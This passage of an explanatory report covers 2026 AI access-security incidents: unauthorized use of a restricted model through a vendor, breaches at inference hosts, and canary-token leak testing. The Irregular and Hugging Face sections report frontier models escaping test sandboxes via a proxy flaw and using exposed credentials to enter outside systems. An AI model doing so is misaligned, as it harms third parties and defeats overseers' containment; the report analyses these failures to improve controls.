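Detection also failed to end the access before Bloomberg's report. Jake Williams, another IANS adviser, said that if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied, it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have excellent systems for spotting unusual use. The group made its use harder to spot by asking for ordinary websites, which would not have triggered a filter looking for cyberattacks. A record of which account used which model would have helped more than such a filter. Summer Fowler, also of IANS, recommends logging who accessed which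 model and why.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the breach had required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". In Hackread's article, he recommends deception, or placing decoys inside a system and watching who touches them. Acalvio sells such technology, but the idea suits this case well. A few invented model names that follow the real pattern would be easy to add, and an honest evaluator would have no reason to try one.

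### How serious the incident was

The incident caused little known harm. Enthusiasts used a restricted model to build simple websites. The House members' letter notes that they did not steal model weights, so Anthropic could still end the access, which Meta could not do after LLaMA's weights leaked.

That assessment depends heavily on the source's word. People who choose dull tasks to avoid notice know they are not supposed to have access, and no independent party has examined their prompts. Anthropic could settle the matter if the vendor environment recorded the prompts, but it has not said whether it did.

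David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the participating companies probably had access to Mythos, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He said that if "some random Discord online forum" had got in, China had too. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) likewise asks why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not got in.

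An intelligence agency could very likely have done what this group did, but neither Lindner nor Daring Fireball offers evidence that one had. The group also had a member whom an Anthropic vendor had already let in, and an outside agency would first have had to obtain such a person. RAND's experts thought that strong states could recruit or plant one, so the worry is reasonable, but Lindner stated it as fact.

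His point about numbers is sound in general but doesn't fit this case well. By Bloomberg's account, the group got access through a firm that evaluated Anthropic's models, not through a company using Mythos to secure its own software. Anthropic could have vetted every Glasswing partner perfectly and still had this incident. The published list of partners left out Anthropic's own vendors, so it was a poor guide to how many organisations could expose the model.

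Daring Fireball also argues that either Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic claims and the lapse was a colossal failure, or the lapse doesn't matter and Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Williams leaned towards the view that Anthropic had exaggerated. He said the failure to detect the group strengthened his belief that Anthropic was holding the model back mainly because it lacked computing capacity. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, had called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

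Poor security is weak evidence about a model's abilities, however, because companies often guard valuable things badly. Mozilla's 271 fixes are real whether or not a contractor's account had too much access. Mythos may well have been both dangerous and badly protected. The fairest criticism of Anthropic is that it announced an unusually dangerous model without making sure the controls on every route to it matched the danger.

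The announcement probably made an attempt at unauthorized access more likely. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was in effect a challenge to outsiders to get in. A developer that restricts a model because it is dangerous can expect people to try to get in on the first day, so it needs to finish checking its vendors' access before it publishes the model's name.

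The Next Web concludes that the incident undermined the logic of Project Glasswing "without entirely defeating it", which seems right. A restricted release gives defenders time only while the developer knows who is using the model, and for two weeks Anthropic apparently did not know. But the project's participants still had the model long before the general public, and nobody has publicly linked an attack to the group that gained unauthorized access.

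The unauthorized use also posed a more immediate problem for Anthropic, which was suing the Department of Defense after the department labelled it a supply chain risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's case rested partly on its argument that it applied rigorous access controls to its most capable models.

### What has happened since

Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Its Project Glasswing page, updated in October 2026, does not mention the incident. The public still has no confirmed name for the vendor, no date for the end of the access, and no response to the claim about other unreleased models.

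The House members' letter, dated 13 May, is the closest thing to an official response. The members asked Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to develop a voluntary framework under which AI developers would give vetted defenders early access to their models. The framework would cover how companies secure vendor environments and revoke access after misuse. The members also asked him to plan for contingencies including unauthorised access to a restricted model and the theft of weights. They wanted a staff briefing within 30 days and a written answer within 45.

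The letter did not open an investigation, and most of it concerns the large number of software flaws that models like Mythos may uncover, rather than the unauthorized use. Other attention from Congress also focused on the model's capabilities. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee a closed-door briefing with a live demonstration of Mythos. A committee aide's account of the briefing emphasized what the model could do for defenders.

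In May, Anthropic loosened the non-disclosure agreements that had kept Glasswing participants from sharing what they found, according to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). This helped defenders warn one another about flaws but did not restrict who could use the model. In June, the Trump administration used export control powers to impose sweeping restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. A bipartisan group of House members demanded an explanation, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). It is unclear whether the April case played any part in the administration's decision.

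The largest change to the access arrangements came on 6 October, when Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include the company's most capable models, among them Claude Mythos 5.1. Members of Project Glasswing are moving to a level called Specialized Access. Taking applications will probably create more accounts for Anthropic to monitor than inviting members did. The announcement concerns customers, and Anthropic has not said whether it now checks each vendor worker's permission for each model.

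## Outside testing firms as holders of access, summer 2026

In late July 2026, Anthropic discovered that test machines run by Irregular, a security company that also tests models for Anthropic's rivals, had an internet connection that neither company knew about. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had acted outside Irregular's tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The Discord group had reached a restricted model through a vendor in April, but there is no sign that anyone used Irregular's access to do the same. Still, four developers had relied on Irregular to contain their models, and none had checked closely enough to notice the open connection.

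### Why testers get unusual access

Customers normally use a model with safeguards, including programs called classifiers that block forbidden requests such as those for malware. Testing this version shows how well the safeguards work but reveals little about what the model could do without them. Developers therefore give some testers a version with the safeguards reduced or switched off, often before the model's release.

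METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, so it did not need a copy of the weights (METR, 2026). The API gave it access to the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. It could also use the API to read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, has had a similar role since at least 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys developers about safety, that the firm had tested a model's ability to evade detection, simulate attacks on networks and exploit security flaws.

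Anthropic says each test run involved in its own incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and testers may repeat a test hundreds or thousands of times. Nobody can watch every step in person, so the machines need automatic monitoring.

A tester's environment is a good target because a thief who found a working key there could use a model that isn't public yet and refuses very few requests.

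### The Irregular case

Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $450 million in September 2025. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report.

The problem came to light after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. According to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

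*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular had confirmed that the incidents at all four companies were part of the same issue, and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. This report is the only source for when Irregular told Meta and Google.

| Developer | How it learned | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From its own review, 23–24 July; it told Irregular on 27 July | 30 July |
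| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | First week of August |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September, in a Bloomberg report |

Constantin's article says that Irregular told all four developers, but Anthropic's account says that Anthropic told Irregular. Both could be right if Irregular meant the other three developers. In that case, Irregular may have found the problem only because Anthropic did, and Anthropic was looking only because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

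The dates of the incidents are also uncertain. Constantin places them in May, but Anthropic dates the earliest of the first three it found to April. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, in a test built by the same partner. If that incident had the same cause as the others, the environment was open, at least at times, for about six months.

Anthropic had missed the fourth incident because its hurried first search overlooked a set of records. It noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many of them from outside cybersecurity testing, and reported no further cases of similar or greater severity.

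### Who was supposed to isolate the tests

Irregular operated the environments in the Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI cases, according to ComplexDiscovery, so it controlled their network connections from day to day. It is not publicly known whether its contracts also made it responsible for checking those connections. The companies give different accounts of the failure.

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines gave them access. It wrote that either company could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs during the tests, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The misunderstanding suggests that nobody had clearly assigned the job of checking.

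OpenAI (2026) said that a "misconfiguration in the testing environment" had given its models internet access. The company promised to review how it works with outside testers but did not accept any blame. According to OpenAI, Irregular had paused the tests, was still auditing them, and had found no effects beyond one website's data.

Irregular said in a statement that the incident was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This fairly describes the technical failure, but it is a weak defence of a firm whose customers pay it to handle dangerous models safely. Irregular told the BBC, according to ITPro, that the Meta incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

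Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Any of the four customers could also have asked for a short test from inside the environment before each evaluation, which would probably have revealed the open connection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company admits that the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, which a vendor had set up in these cases.

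Constantin argues that the affair is about supplier management rather than model capability. That is right about the open connection, but it leaves out the models' conduct. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in ways that favoured carrying on. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will behave well if a vendor's containment fails.

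The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that month but caught it much sooner. OpenAI reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in a test that began on 25 July, without telling the models exactly how they could use it. AISI's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 unsanctioned events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

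At Irregular, by contrast, neither the firm nor its customers noticed for months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. AISI's experience suggests that monitoring matters at least as much as isolation, because monitoring also works when a tester has a good reason to leave the connection open.

### Suppliers in the Hugging Face incident

No outside testing firm was involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was running the test in its own isolated environment, but suppliers' software and other people's credentials played a part.

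The test machines needed to install software packages. To avoid connecting them directly to public package sites, OpenAI routed their requests through a package proxy, a program that fetches packages and keeps copies for later use. OpenAI hosted the proxy, but another company had written it, and it contained a flaw that nobody had reported (OpenAI, 2026). The models used this flaw to get out of the test environment. OpenAI later told the supplier about this flaw and others that its models had found in the product.

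OpenAI could not have installed a fix for an unknown flaw, so this failure is harder to blame on carelessness than the one at Irregular. However, the proxy connected the sealed environment to the outside world, and OpenAI relied heavily on a supplier's code to keep that connection safe. Copying in a fixed set of packages before the test would have removed the connection but made the test harder to run.

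The models also found publicly exposed credentials, which OpenAI says they used to enter four accounts on four other services. In two of those accounts they only read data. OpenAI found a few more such accounts from other tests. It said it would notify the services' owners and had seen no evidence of wider effects on the services. The account owners had no part in OpenAI's test, but had left their credentials exposed, as thousands of developers had on GitHub.

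### More evaluators, more ways in

Many people who worry about AI safety concluded that developers need more outside scrutiny, because a developer has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe and its staff may share the same blind spots. OpenAI accepted much of this argument in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which presents outside assessments as a way to check its safety claims.

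When outsiders cannot test a model properly, the public has to trust the developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes one such case, in which OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards but AISI could not verify the final version. Anthropic's fourth incident also supports the case for scrutiny, because the company found it while preparing records for an outside reviewer.

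In September the developers promised much deeper access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. These evaluators would work inside the company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access.

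On 18 September Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could see far more than Irregular did. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will watch models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff. They would learn training methods and plans. Each would also need accounts that someone could steal, and a budget of this size implies many people. Engadget reports that Accenture will also work with other AI companies, so a break-in at Accenture could affect several developers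 at once.

Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should be able to see. Public debate has focused instead on their independence. More than 100 researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with AI developers and receive no payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator can meet these sensible conditions and still have poor security.

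Security and independence can also conflict. A developer that logs every file an evaluator opens can catch a thief using the account, but it can also see what the evaluator is investigating. Confidentiality terms protect secrets, but they can also give the company under assessment some control over what the public reads. METR notes that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public report on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

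OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that, depending on the task, these organisations can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, and can talk to researchers. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed complained that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

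Keeping outsiders off Slack is reasonable for security, since a single stolen account could expose years of messages. But an evaluator who can't read staff messages will struggle to find out whether employees are ignoring a safety rule. The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered employee-like access. It is less clear whether every evaluator should have it, and a small team with wide access to internal messages might be enough to check the company's commitments.

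A developer can also avoid the risk by not giving a tester access. According to ITPro, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which it had not done before in its pre-release testing. Whatever the reason, the public loses a check by an experienced government tester.

### Proposals for safer outside testing

One proposal is to have evaluators work inside the developer's own environment and leave the model, keys and files there, as Mercor's experts could. This would suit Apollo and the other embedded teams, who need to see a lot of internal material. It would also end the confusion over who maintains the network, because the developer would. However, OpenAI's own environment also failed in the Hugging Face incident, which is a reason not to expect too much from the proposal. Evaluators would also have to trust machines and records controlled by the company they are assessing.

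A second approach is tiered access, which gives evaluators only what their question requires. The tiers could follow Hurel and colleagues' scheme of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. OpenAI's agreements similarly vary access by task. thezvi quotes terms under which Apollo sees training data and records of interventions in training, while Transluce, which is examining the quality of OpenAI's tests, sees those tests and their results. A firm that measures hacking ability may need a model without safeguards but has little use for the training data.

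Tiered access limits what a thief could take from any one evaluator. It works less well for open-ended investigations, since an evaluator may not know in advance where the evidence is. The developer also usually decides who gets which tier, so it could use security as an excuse to withhold embarrassing material from evaluators. An evaluator should at least be free to say publicly what it asked for and did not get. Apollo has a similar right to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

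Security standards for the evaluators themselves would address the Irregular failure most directly. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the incidents, and resumed them with a set of practices that it asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept:

- Tests run in a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
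- The sandbox can connect only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it.
- The instructions say which systems the model may and may not touch.
- An automatic monitor watches the test, stops it if the model goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

The rule about keys is especially useful against theft, because someone who takes over a test machine will find no key to steal. The monitor would help even if the sandbox failed. But Anthropic has not said who inspects the testers or what happens to one that breaks the rules. A tester that misunderstands its own network could also sincerely promise to follow all four rules and still break them. The practices don't cover embedded evaluators, whose main risk is what they learn rather than what a model does on their machines.

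OpenAI said it would review how it sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and incident reporting, and that Irregular was preparing a white paper on testing models safely. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

If strict standards become too expensive for small firms to meet, developers will depend even more on the same few testers, and one mistake will again affect several developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include AI developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The Straits Times reports Anthropic's view that funding for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Such a fund could help small firms meet the standards by paying for secure test environments as well as staff.

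When developers share testers, a problem that one customer finds may affect the others. Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which is reasonably fast. The public waited about seven weeks longer to learn that Google was involved. A contract could require the tester to warn every affected customer within a day or two, and could set a date from which the tester may disclose the problem publicly, so that disclosure doesn't depend on each developer's choice.

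## Breaches at firms that host models and store keys, April to November 2026

A hosting company keeps a customer's files and keys for as long as the customer stays, whereas a testing firm works with a model for days or weeks. Between April and November 2026, intruders broke into several companies that run software or AI models for others, or that store the keys to them. The intruders mostly sought secrets they could use elsewhere. In the best-documented case, at the inference provider Fireworks AI, intruders also reached some incomplete model weights.

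### What a host holds

Besides the open models it offers to everyone, an inference provider stores models that customers have fine-tuned and the datasets they used. Customers' prompts and the models' answers also pass through its machines. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, providers commonly store these prompts and answers for purposes such as training, safety and abuse monitoring, sometimes for days and sometimes indefinitely.

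Secrets take up far less space and may be worth more to a thief. Programmers who keep passwords and keys out of their code often give them to the host as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The host has to supply these values in a form the program can read, so an intruder with enough rights in the host's systems can often read them too, even if the host encrypts its disks.

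CX Today's *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (2026) notes that AI gateways and model endpoints may hold credentials for cloud platforms, databases and a company's internal applications.

### Vercel, Braintrust and OpenCode

In April, Vercel, which hosts websites and other online applications, disclosed that someone had gained access to some of its internal systems. iTnews' *Cloud deployment firm Vercel breached, advises secrets rotation* reported that the company blamed a "small, third-party AI tool". The tool came from Context.ai. Vercel advised customers to rotate their secrets, which means replacing them and cancelling the old ones. Vercel (2026) declared the incident closed on 16 October.

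Braintrust sells software for monitoring AI models, and its customers store keys with it so that the software can connect to those models. Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, reports that the company noticed suspicious activity on 4 May in one of its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud accounts. It locked the account and replaced its own internal credentials.

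Braintrust asked all its customers to replace their keys, although it had found only one affected customer, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. A spokesperson said there was "no evidence of a breach at this time". This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that someone had entered its AWS account without authorisation, unless "breach" meant proof that the intruder had taken data. The advice was sensible either way, since replacing a key does little harm compared with leaving a stolen one in use.

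In October, thieves stole API keys in a breach at OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, and unauthorised charges followed. A claim that someone used the stolen access for distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is disputed. The charges alone can't settle this, because a thief who resold access would also run up large bills. The content of the requests would be better evidence.

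### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to David's summary of the company's first bulletin, the intruder had read environment variables used in evaluation jobs, in what Fireworks described as a limited number of customer accounts. The variables included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. An evaluation job runs test questions through a model and grades the answers. Another company's model often does the grading, and the job then needs a key to that company's service.

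At that stage Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic. It then brought in Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and on 9 November it reported that the intruder had obtained account and billing information, but no payment card numbers. For a limited set of accounts, the intruder had also reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. A customer who had read only the first bulletin might have replaced its keys and not worried about its data.

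The update also described a second event, which began on 23 October with a security incident at a cloud company that housed Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, the attacker used that incident to get into the machines and run an unauthorised workload, which exposed more customer data. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks noticed the activity the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the attackers gained access to tens of thousands of files.

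Press accounts disagree about which event exposed the weights. UNN attributes the loss of datasets and "partially created" models to the first event, while Inc. Russia's account starts with the incident of 23 October. Customers need to know which event it was because the two exposed different machines at different times.

Fireworks linked the activity to a group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. The company has not said how the intruders first obtained its internal credentials, so customers can't tell whether it has blocked that route.

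### How the damage reached Uber, Cursor and Notion

The following timeline combines dates from the companies' notices, as reported by David, Inc. Russia and UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*.

| Date in 2026 | At Fireworks | At its customers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Finds the misuse and starts containment | |
| 7 October | | Someone uses the compromised credentials to read Uber's data |
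| 9 October | Notifies Uber | Uber cuts its data connections |
| 24 October | Attacker enters development machines through the cloud supplier | |
| 29 October | | Cursor's marketplace cache serves a tampered extension for about 11 hours |
| 30 October | | Cursor warns its customers |
| 1 November | | Cursor blocks the last activity it detected |
| 2 November | Notifies Notion | |
| 3 November | | Notion disconnects from Fireworks |
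| 9 November | Publishes its update | Notion begins to notify affected customers |
| 10 November | | Uber files notices with state attorneys general |

**Uber** lost the personal data of nearly 150,000 drivers, including their names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers. The attacker read the data the day after Fireworks began containment. Fireworks could lock its own systems, but the data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber did not hear of the problem for another two days, and it cut the connections the day it was told. A warning on 6 October would probably have protected the data, even if Fireworks knew little more than that someone was misusing its credentials.

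The attacker used a key that **Cursor** had issued to Fireworks and read records from Cursor's coding agents, which are programs that write and run code for users. These records can contain passwords because an agent may read settings files or run commands that include them. The attacker then used credentials from the records to place a tampered extension for Anthropic's Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace cache.

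Programmers install such extensions, and their computers tend to hold many keys. Anthropic had no part in the breach, but its product's name would have made the extension look trustworthy. The thief had moved from a hosting company to one of its customers, and from there to software that the customer's users might install.

**Notion** used Fireworks to run open models that answered users' questions. It also used Fireworks to classify questions for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. When Fireworks first contacted Notion, Notion's developers thought the incident affected only synthetic test data. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records might have leaked, and the list of exposed data was final two days later.

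The records were transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. They left out users' names and workspace numbers, and most had no direct link to an account. But they kept everything people had typed, including any passwords.

Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives about 1% of users. The two figures measure different things, since a workspace may have one member or thousands. Notion suspended Insights and stopped using all models on Fireworks' servers.

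All three companies traced their incidents to Fireworks, but as David points out, none of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion caused them. The break-in through the cloud supplier can't explain the Uber incident, because the attacker read Uber's data on 7 October, more than two weeks earlier. UA.News's account of the Notion leak, taken from TechCrunch, does begin at the cloud supplier, however. The same people may have carried out both attacks, or the buyer of a stolen key may have acted separately from the thief.

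The breaches seem to have done Fireworks little harm with investors. UNN reports that the company was negotiating a funding round that could value it at $30 billion to $40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July.

### What "incomplete weights" could mean

"Incomplete" could mean several things. The thief may have copied only some of a model's files, which would normally leave it unable to run. Or the model may have been partway through training. UNN's phrase "partially created" fits this second meaning, though it may be a loose translation. A model from late in its training can run and may perform almost as well as the finished one.

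A third possibility is that the files held only a customer's changes to a public model. Releasebot's *Fireworks AI Release Notes* (2026) shows that Fireworks trains models for customers as well as running them, and that its training service supports a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If one table of weights, W, has d rows and d columns, LoRA learns two narrow tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns. The tuned model then uses

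W + BA.

The original table has d² numbers and the correction has only 2dr. With d = 8,192 and r = 16 (values chosen for illustration), the table has about 67 million numbers and the correction has 262,144, or 0.4% as many. A thief who took only the correction would have an incomplete model, but could download the rest for free.

Someone who has a customer's dataset and the same public model can repeat the fine-tuning and produce something close to the customer's model without having its weights. For a customer that tuned an open model, losing the dataset may therefore be worse than losing the weights.

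Fireworks has not said which models were involved or whose they were. It sells access to open models, and nothing published suggests that it held the weights of a restricted frontier model. The phrase "incomplete weights" is therefore evidence that customers' own models were at risk, not that a model like Claude Mythos had leaked.

### Fake keys in two million prompts

The companies in these cases disclosed their own breaches. HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, found a way to test hosts without relying on their disclosures. On 19 November, *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that his team had placed canary tokens in about two million prompts. A canary token is a fake secret whose use reveals that someone has read the place where it was stored.

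Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of AWS keys, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. The keys belonged to an empty account, so using them would leave a record without giving a thief anything to steal. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so he could trace any later use to that request. He also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and compared which routes led to the secrets being used.

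The tests ran from July to November, and Moore found signs of break-ins at at least three hosts. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, and The Hacker News reports that none of the three hosts knew until Dragos told them. The same attacker appeared to have compromised two of them, because someone used secrets from both on a single rented server.

In the largest case, the attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October and stole every test request sent in those periods. If the attacker had copied only a random 98.5% of the traffic, the chance of copying every one of 200 test requests would have been about 5% (0.985^200). If the test prompts looked like ordinary ones, this supports Dragos's view that the attacker almost certainly copied real customers' requests too.

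The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it entered the host's systems. Protection around the machines that run the model, such as confidential computing, would not have helped if the prompts were readable at that entry point.

The thief tested some keys within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of requests to AWS. These included attempts to find more secrets and to gain access to Bedrock, Amazon's AI model service. The attempts to access Bedrock fit the LLMjacking trade.

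Moore also found that resellers on one marketplace for AI processing were reading what customers sent, which required no break-in. They offered models at the lowest prices and turned on ordinary logging. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, manually tried passwords from two prompts. A routing service had been forwarding some of its customers' traffic to the marketplace without telling them. It has since told Dragos that it stopped.

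The remaining cases concern companies that kept or passed on prompts. A Chinese AI laboratory's machines opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", so the settings appear to have made no difference. The same thing happened with prompts sent to American hosts that resell the laboratory's models.

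In one case, someone posted a secret address in a workplace chat 24 days after Moore had sent it. Within two minutes, people opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai.

The Hacker News writes that the research does not name the laboratory. Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití*, a short Czech summary of the Ars Technica report, identifies it as MiniMax. This is weak evidence for such an accusation, especially since UA.News' summary of the same report does not name the laboratory.

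### How far the findings go

This kind of test can show that someone read a prompt, but it misses a thief who stores prompts for training, or who takes business plans and ignores keys. The true number may therefore be higher than three. The count also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the test prompts were not a random sample of the industry's traffic.

A login with a key found in a customer's prompt is stronger evidence of misuse than a visit to a web address found in one. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with the key, but an automatic system might open the address for a more innocent reason, such as checking it for malware. That explanation is less plausible if the host had promised not to keep the prompt, and it can't account for an address that turned up in a staff chat weeks later.

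Moore is also less sure where a prompt leaked than where he sent it, because the host may have forwarded it, as the router did with the marketplace. His team traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify. A theft that looks like a break-in at one host may have happened at one of its suppliers.

Dragos sells security products, and its article recommends the kind of monitoring it used. But the study is hard to dismiss as marketing, because several hosts have since admitted to problems of their own.

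### What the hosts said

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises the explanations from three hosts.

| Host | What it said went wrong | What was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts to three open models from June and July |
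| Phala | An attacker took over a server and obtained application credentials | Requests to one DeepSeek model on 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent requests to MiniMax's own interface | Some requests to MiniMax models from 28 May to 11 November |

Together AI had kept samples of prompts, so somebody could download them months later. Deleting prompts quickly would have limited that loss, but it would have done little at Phala, where the attacker controlled a server that was processing requests. Moore made the same point about the thefts he recorded: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

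Novita's mistake lasted more than five months and involved no attacker. It shows how a customer's prompt could reach a model's developer even though the customer had chosen another company to run the model. It may account for some of the traffic that Moore saw going back to a Chinese laboratory, but only if that laboratory was MiniMax. After an incident at another company, a fourth host, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it completed security tests.

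### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter automatically chooses from more than 80 providers based on price, availability and other factors unless the customer names one, according to 一色 in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*. Two identical requests can therefore go to different companies, and a customer who keeps the default settings may not know which host has read its prompts.

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some because they belonged to providers the researchers had flagged and the rest as a precaution. The researchers had found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

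ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both name Together AI, Phala and Novita as the three providers that OpenRouter removed, and both cite BleepingComputer. However, a summary in Network Security Magazine says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had identified the removed providers, and the anoni.net article says that OpenRouter still had not done so by 1 December. OpenRouter's announcement included a list of notices from providers, which somebody may have mistaken for a list of the removed ones. Publishing an honest account of a breach does not show that a host was one of the three.

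OpenRouter has warned its own customers but has otherwise stayed silent, so a company that used one of these hosts directly, or through another router, has to learn of the problem from the host.

The more lasting change is that OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to test providers regularly. OpenRouter's documentation describes providers' policies as their own terms state them, so zero-retention status had reflected only what providers promised. The 125 endpoints must now pass validation to regain that status. Regular tests should catch careless hosts and clumsy thieves, but a dishonest host could learn to recognise the fake keys and avoid using them, so OpenRouter will have to keep changing the keys.

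### Open models, customers' models and restricted models

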